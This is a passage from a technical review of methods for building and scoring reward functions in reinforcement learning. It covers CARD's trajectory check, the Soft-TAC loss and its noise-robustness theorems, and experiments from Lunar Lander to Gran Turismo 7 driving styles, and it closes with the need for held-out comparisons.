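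These savings are in computation, and the study did not measure human effort. The method also needs a formula for success on the task, such as the distance a robot has run. Zhang and colleagues note that such a formula is hard to write for qualities like a "nice" gait. If the formula is wrong, the method will find a reward function that trains the wrong behaviour. On HumanoidBench, for example, it could favour one that trains the robot to hop backwards. Early stopping therefore complements a check against human preferences but can't replace it.

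### Screening reward functions written by language models

CARD, the system by Sun and colleagues, avoids some training runs by first checking whether a revised reward function ranks successful trajectories above failed ones. It collects 100 trajectories from each policy it trains, and a revised function passes if it gets at least 80% of the comparisons right. If the function fails, CARD gives the language model that writes the reward functions the share of correct comparisons and details of two trajectories.

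The labels require no human time because the simulator automatically detects whether each attempt succeeded. On 12 simulated robot-arm tasks, CARD did as well as or better than the other automated methods. It matched or beat expert-written reward functions on ten of the tasks and clearly beat them on three.

CARD also used far fewer language model tokens than Eureka, about 14,000 per task compared with 663,000. Most of this 47-fold reduction comes from requesting three reward functions per task instead of 96, which accounts for a factor of 32. The rest comes from shorter queries, and the trajectory check contributes little.

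The check can save only a little training in this setup. One run took between half an hour and about four hours on a single graphics processor, depending on the task. With two revisions per task, skipping both would save between one and about eight hours. The check could save more in a search with dozens of candidates. The racing system of Ma and colleagues uses the TAC to screen whole batches.

The comparisons also help the language model write better code. In a task where the robot has to unlock a door, the first revision made no difference. For the second, the language model received feedback that successes should earn more than failures, and it added a large reward for completing the task. The success rate then rose considerably. When Sun and colleagues left out this feedback on three tasks, performance dropped, but it also dropped when they left out either of the other two kinds of feedback.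 A third revision made results considerably worse on two tasks.

CARD still has to train at least one policy to get its first trajectories. *PROF* (2025) avoids this by using existing recordings. It scores a reward function by how often the function ranks an expert's demonstrations above other recorded behaviour and noisy copies of trajectories. This requires only a few demonstrations and no new interaction with the environment. The main risk is that the other recordings are of unknown quality. If some are as good as the expert's, a correct reward function will lose points for scoring them equally.

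*ENPIRE* (2026) further reduces the human work needed for real robots. A person records a few minutes of successes and failures and specifies the precision, recall and speed that the reward function must reach. A coding agent then does the remaining work of building the function. In one example, the agent built a reward function that uses two camera views to detect whether a zip tie is fastened, and tuned it to respond within 150 milliseconds. In another, it combined vision with measurements of depth and contact force to judge whether a pin had gone into a hole.

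The agent can't train on the test recordings or change how the scores are computed, but it can study the cases that its reward function gets wrong. After many attempts, its choices may fit those few minutes of video better than they fit new situations. A second set of recordings that the agent never sees would show whether this had happened, and would take a few more minutes of human work.

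## Training a reward function to maximise the alignment score

After its Lunar Lander user study, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* finds the weights automatically by training a reward model to agree with the human comparisons as closely as possible.

### Replacing the count with a curve

Reward models usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This doesn't work with the TAC, because the TAC counts correctly and incorrectly ordered pairs. Suppose a person prefers the first of two trajectories, but the reward function gives them returns of 3 and 5. Raising the first return to 3.1 is an improvement, but the score stays the same because the pair is still in the wrong order. The score jumps when the first return reaches the second, and its gradient is zero everywhere else.

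Soft-TAC replaces each pair's +1 or −1 with a smooth curve:

Soft-TAC = average of y × tanh(α × ΔG)

ΔG is the first trajectory's return minus the second's. The label y is 1 if the person preferred the first, −1 if the person preferred the second, and 0 for a tie. The function tanh rises from −1 to 1 and passes through 0 at 0, and α sets how steeply it rises. The loss is 1 − Soft-TAC, so it runs from 0 to 2. With α = 1, the pair above contributes −0.964 to Soft-TAC, and increasing the first return to 3.1 raises this to −0.956. As α grows, the curve approaches a step function and, if there are no ties, Soft-TAC approaches the TAC. A tie adds nothing to Soft-TAC, so the reward model learns nothing from it.

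Kharyal and colleagues smooth the ranks so that they change with even small changes in the returns. Their loss takes one trajectory from each rating category and compares the smoothed ranks of the predicted returns with the ratings. For returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, the ordinary ranks are 1, 0 and 2, and a small change in any return doesn't affect them. The smoothed ranks are 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5. Kharyal and colleagues point out that only gradient methods need the smoothing. For a reward function with eight weights, as in Lunar Lander, a program could also try many sets of weights and keep the one with the highest TAC.

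### One badly mispredicted pair

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for reward models, is already differentiable. It differs from Soft-TAC most on pairs that the reward model gets badly wrong. If z is the preferred trajectory's return minus the other trajectory's return, the gradient with respect to z has magnitude 1/(1 + e^z) for cross-entropy and 1 − tanh²(z) for Soft-TAC with α = 1.

| Lead of the preferred trajectory | Cross-entropy | Soft-TAC |
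|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.993 | 0.0002 |
| −1 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.0002 |

At a lead of −5, the cross-entropy gradient is over 5,000 times as large as Soft-TAC's. Soft-TAC concentrates on close pairs and almost ignores pairs where the reward model strongly disagrees with the label. This helps if the label is wrong or if no reward function of the chosen form could fit it, but does harm if the label is right and the reward model needs to learn from it.

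A toy example in *Two Acts* has five items with feature values from 0 to 4 and a reward of w times the feature. Four comparisons correctly favour the higher of two neighbouring items, and a fifth wrongly favours 2 over 4. With Soft-TAC, w rose to about 2.3, where the wrong label had almost no effect. With cross-entropy, w hardly grew because the wrong label kept pulling it down about four times as hard as each correct label pulled it up. The four correct labels balance the wrong one at a w of about 0.53. However, any positive w ranks the five items correctly and gets the same TAC, 0.6. The size of w matters only if the reward has other terms that stay fixed.

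Ignoring bad mistakes can also slow learning. Zhang and Sabuncu found this in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (2018) when they tested mean absolute error, which has the same form as Soft-TAC's loss when there are two classes. On correctly labelled photographs in 100 categories, cross-entropy reached 39.9% accuracy after seven passes through the data, while mean absolute error reached only 38.3% after 2,000. The effect was milder with ten categories, so it may be milder still with two.

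### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem in *Two Acts* assumes that the comparisons contain no mistakes or cycles, that some reward function of the chosen form fits them all, and that α goes to infinity. Under these assumptions, a reward function minimises the loss exactly when it ranks every training pair as the person did. In that limit the loss is 1 − TAC, so minimising the Soft-TAC loss maximises TAC.

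The second theorem allows wrong labels. The chance of a mistake can vary from pair to pair but must stay below one half for every pair. If α again goes to infinity and some reward function fits every clean preference, minimising the expected loss on the noisy labels gives the same result as minimising it on clean ones. The proof uses a result from Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017), in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*. For any pair, Soft-TAC's losses under the two possible labels add up to 2. If the loss under the correct label is L and the label is wrong with probability η, the expected loss is therefore

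(1 − η)L + η(2 − L) = 2η + (1 − 2η)L.

When η is below one half, lowering the clean loss L also lowers the noisy loss. This argument fails for cross-entropy because its losses for the two possible labels don't add up to a constant.

If η is the same for every pair, the argument holds for any α. If η varies, pairs with more reliable labels count for more, which can change the best compromise between pairs. Because tanh stays below 1 at any finite α, the loss never reaches zero, so no reward function can avoid the compromise by bringing the loss to zero on every pair.

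For that case, Ghosh and colleagues prove only that the reward function learned from noisy labels has a clean loss of at most ρ/(1 − 2η_max), where ρ is the lowest possible clean loss and η_max is the highest error rate. With ρ = 0.1 and η_max = 0.4, this bound is 0.5. Since every reversed pair has a loss above 1, the bound guarantees only that the reward function reverses fewer than half the pairs.

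The experiments all use α = 1, because an infinite α would bring back the step function and its zero gradient. At α = 1, Soft-TAC can be higher for the reward function with the lower TAC. Suppose one reward function ranks two pairs correctly, each by a margin of 0.1, and another ranks the first pair correctly by a margin of 3 but reverses the second by 0.1. Their TACs are 1 and 0, but their Soft-TACs are 0.10 and 0.45. Raising α to 30 changes the Soft-TACs to 0.995 and 0.002, which puts the two functions in the right order. Multiplying the rewards by 30 would have the same effect, but this isn't always possible, because some of a reward model's weights may be fixed or limited in size.

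The second theorem also assumes unlimited data. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a loss of the same form with limited data in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*. They trained reward models on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, in which the larger digit was usually preferred, and tested whether the models picked the larger digit in 1,000 new pairs.

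| Training labels flipped | Accuracy, cross-entropy | Accuracy, loss like Soft-TAC's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.8% | 91.2% |
| 20% | 73.9% | 85.6% |
| 40% | 58.3% | 68.8% |

The second loss did better at every noise level, but its accuracy still fell by 22 points, a drop the theorem alone would not suggest. Nishimori and colleagues also note that such losses recover only the order of the true rewards. Cross-entropy can also recover their sizes if people choose as the Bradley-Terry model assumes. Those sizes determine, for example, how much crash risk is acceptable under a driving reward.

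### Lunar Lander, Reacher and Hopper

*Two Acts* compares Soft-TAC with cross-entropy in several tasks, with labels from different sources.

| Task | Comparisons | Source of the labels | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 148 | One researcher watching clips | 8 weights |
| Reacher | About 9,900 per person | Ratings from 7 people | Neural networks |
| Hopper | About 5,700 per person | Ratings from 6 people | Neural networks |
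| Racing, fast | 1,429 | A rule: the shorter lap time wins | 1 weight |
| Racing, aggressive or timid | 118 | Experts ranking videos | 2 weights |

In Lunar Lander, the researchers fitted ten reward models with each loss and trained one agent on each model. The Soft-TAC agents landed on the pad in 70% of test episodes and the cross-entropy agents in 50%, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.29). Cross-entropy's standard error of 0.167 is the largest possible for ten results averaging 0.5, so five of its agents must have landed every time and five never. The Soft-TAC result is close to the 63% that participants with the score had achieved by hand.

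Agents trained on the environment's default reward landed every time, although that reward has a TAC of only 0.62, compared with 0.80 to 0.88 for the 20 learned reward functions. These scores favour the learned functions, which were fitted to the same 148 comparisons used to calculate the TAC. The default also gives large rewards for approaching the pad and staying upright, which may help an agent learn in a way the TAC doesn't measure.

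The researchers trained separate reward models on each person's ratings for Reacher and for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and measured the agents' returns under the environment's own reward. In Reacher, the average return was −23.3 with Soft-TAC and −30.6 with cross-entropy. Soft-TAC did better for six of the seven people, but one person's ratings account for more than 60% of the gap. The reported p-value of 0.055 is one-sided, and a two-sided test gives 0.11. In Hopper, the average return was 1,011 with Soft-TAC and 991 with cross-entropy, and each loss did better for three people.

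### Driving styles in Gran Turismo 7

Soft-TAC shows its clearest advantage in Gran Turismo 7, a realistic racing game. Instead of using human labels, the researchers recorded 56 drives by the game's built-in drivers and ranked them by lap time. The reward model learned only the weight for progress along the track, while the other weights kept their default values. The results are averages over six training runs, each tested with 552 cars.

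| Reward | Progress weight | TAC | Lap time | Unfinished laps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft-TAC | 3.9 to 8.2 | 0.97 | 270.7 s | 1.2 |
| Cross-entropy | About 0.5 | 0.965 | 277.7 s | 11.0 |
| Default | 1 | not reported | 276.0 s | 5.0 |

Soft-TAC's seven-second advantage over cross-entropy is statistically significant (p = 0.003). On a second track with more corners, the same learned reward functions gave lap times of 135.9 seconds for Soft-TAC and 137.4 seconds for cross-entropy.

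The reward model had only one weight to adjust, so it could not fit every pair. Cross-entropy kept the weight low to limit the loss on the pairs it got wrong, while Soft-TAC left those pairs wrong and raised the weight. The two kinds of reward function rank nearly all 1,429 pairs the same way, so their TACs are almost equal. The agents differed because Soft-TAC made the weight on progress larger relative to the fixed terms. Resistance to wrong labels can't explain the difference, because the lap times were exact. A designer who wanted faster laps might have raised the weight by hand, but the experiment did not test this.

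For the other styles, experts ranked videos of races from most aggressive to most timid, without seeing any measurements. The reward model learned a weight for overtaking and a penalty for collisions.

| Style and reward | Overtaking attempts | Collisions | Times off the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive, Soft-TAC | 4.0 | 24.1 | 7.9 |
| Aggressive, cross-entropy | 3.6 | 19.0 | 3.9 |
| Aggressive, default | 4.0 | 9.3 | 3.7 |
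| Timid, Soft-TAC | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Timid, cross-entropy | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.8 |
| Timid, default | 2.7 | 4.4 | 2.5 |

Soft-TAC produced two clearly different driving styles. Its aggressive agents left the track about twice as often as those trained with cross-entropy, but they did not clearly attempt more overtaking, which is the main behaviour the researchers meant by aggression. Its timid agents were more cautious than the cross-entropy agents on every measure, though none of these differences was significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple tests. The default reward appears twice because the researchers picked saved policies to suit each style. This selection alone roughly halved collisions under the default reward, so it accounts for some of the contrast between styles.

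The timid reward functions also have negative TACs, from −0.24 to −0.27 with Soft-TAC. If there were no ties, they ranked more than 60% of the experts' pairs the wrong way round, but they trained timid drivers. The fixed terms probably favoured the faster, more aggressive races in the recordings by more than the two adjustable weights could offset, but the weights still changed what a new agent learned.

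### Why the reward then needs fresh comparisons

The TAC works as a test when the reward function was written without reference to the comparisons. If a computer has adjusted the function to fit the comparisons, a high TAC on those same comparisons mainly shows that the fitting worked. The same is true, to a lesser degree, if a person changes the weights 89 times while watching the score.

For example, suppose six taxi rides, A to F, take 10, 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 minutes, and the passenger always prefers the shorter one. The training pairs are A over B, C over D and E over F. In the worst case, a reward model that can score each ride separately gives them scores of 1, 0, 3, 2, 5 and 4. It then ranks all three training pairs correctly, for a TAC of 1, but reverses the 12 remaining pairs, for a TAC of −1. Averaged over every ordering that fits the training pairs, the model would get half of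 the new pairs right, for a TAC of 0. If a reward function has only a single weight, on duration, any weight that ranks A above B also ranks the other 14 pairs correctly.

Neural networks are closer to the flexible model, and Zhang and Sabuncu cite evidence that such networks can memorise even random labels. Each network in the Reacher and Hopper experiments had over 30,000 weights and learned from at most 159 ratings. A reward function with eight weights can memorise much less, but *Two Acts* also used the TAC to decide when to stop training, which is another way of fitting the comparisons. The paper describes no held-out comparisons, so its scores for learned reward functions measure how well they fit the comparisons used in training. The evidence that those reward functions work comes from training agents with them, which is the test that the score was meant to replace.

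The test pairs should come from drives that are not used in training. The 1,429 racing comparisons cover 93% of all possible pairs of the 56 drives, so if pairs were held back at random, both drives in nearly every test pair would also appear in many training pairs. A model that has learned to rank drive A above B and B above C will also rank A above C without being trained on that pair. Setting aside 12 whole drives would avoid this and still provide up to 66 test pairs.

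With few labels, a held-out test set is too small to give a precise score. Keeping 30 of the 148 Lunar Lander comparisons for testing would have given a TAC of 0.84 a standard error of about 0.1, far larger than the 0.01 gap between the two losses' average scores. Cross-validation makes better use of the labels. The designer splits the comparisons into five parts, fits the weights on four, tests them on the fifth, and repeats until each part has been the test set. Fitting eight weights five times takes little computation because it requires no agent training.

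Held-out comparisons have the same gaps as the original recordings, so the designer also needs new comparisons that include behaviour from an agent trained on the learned reward.
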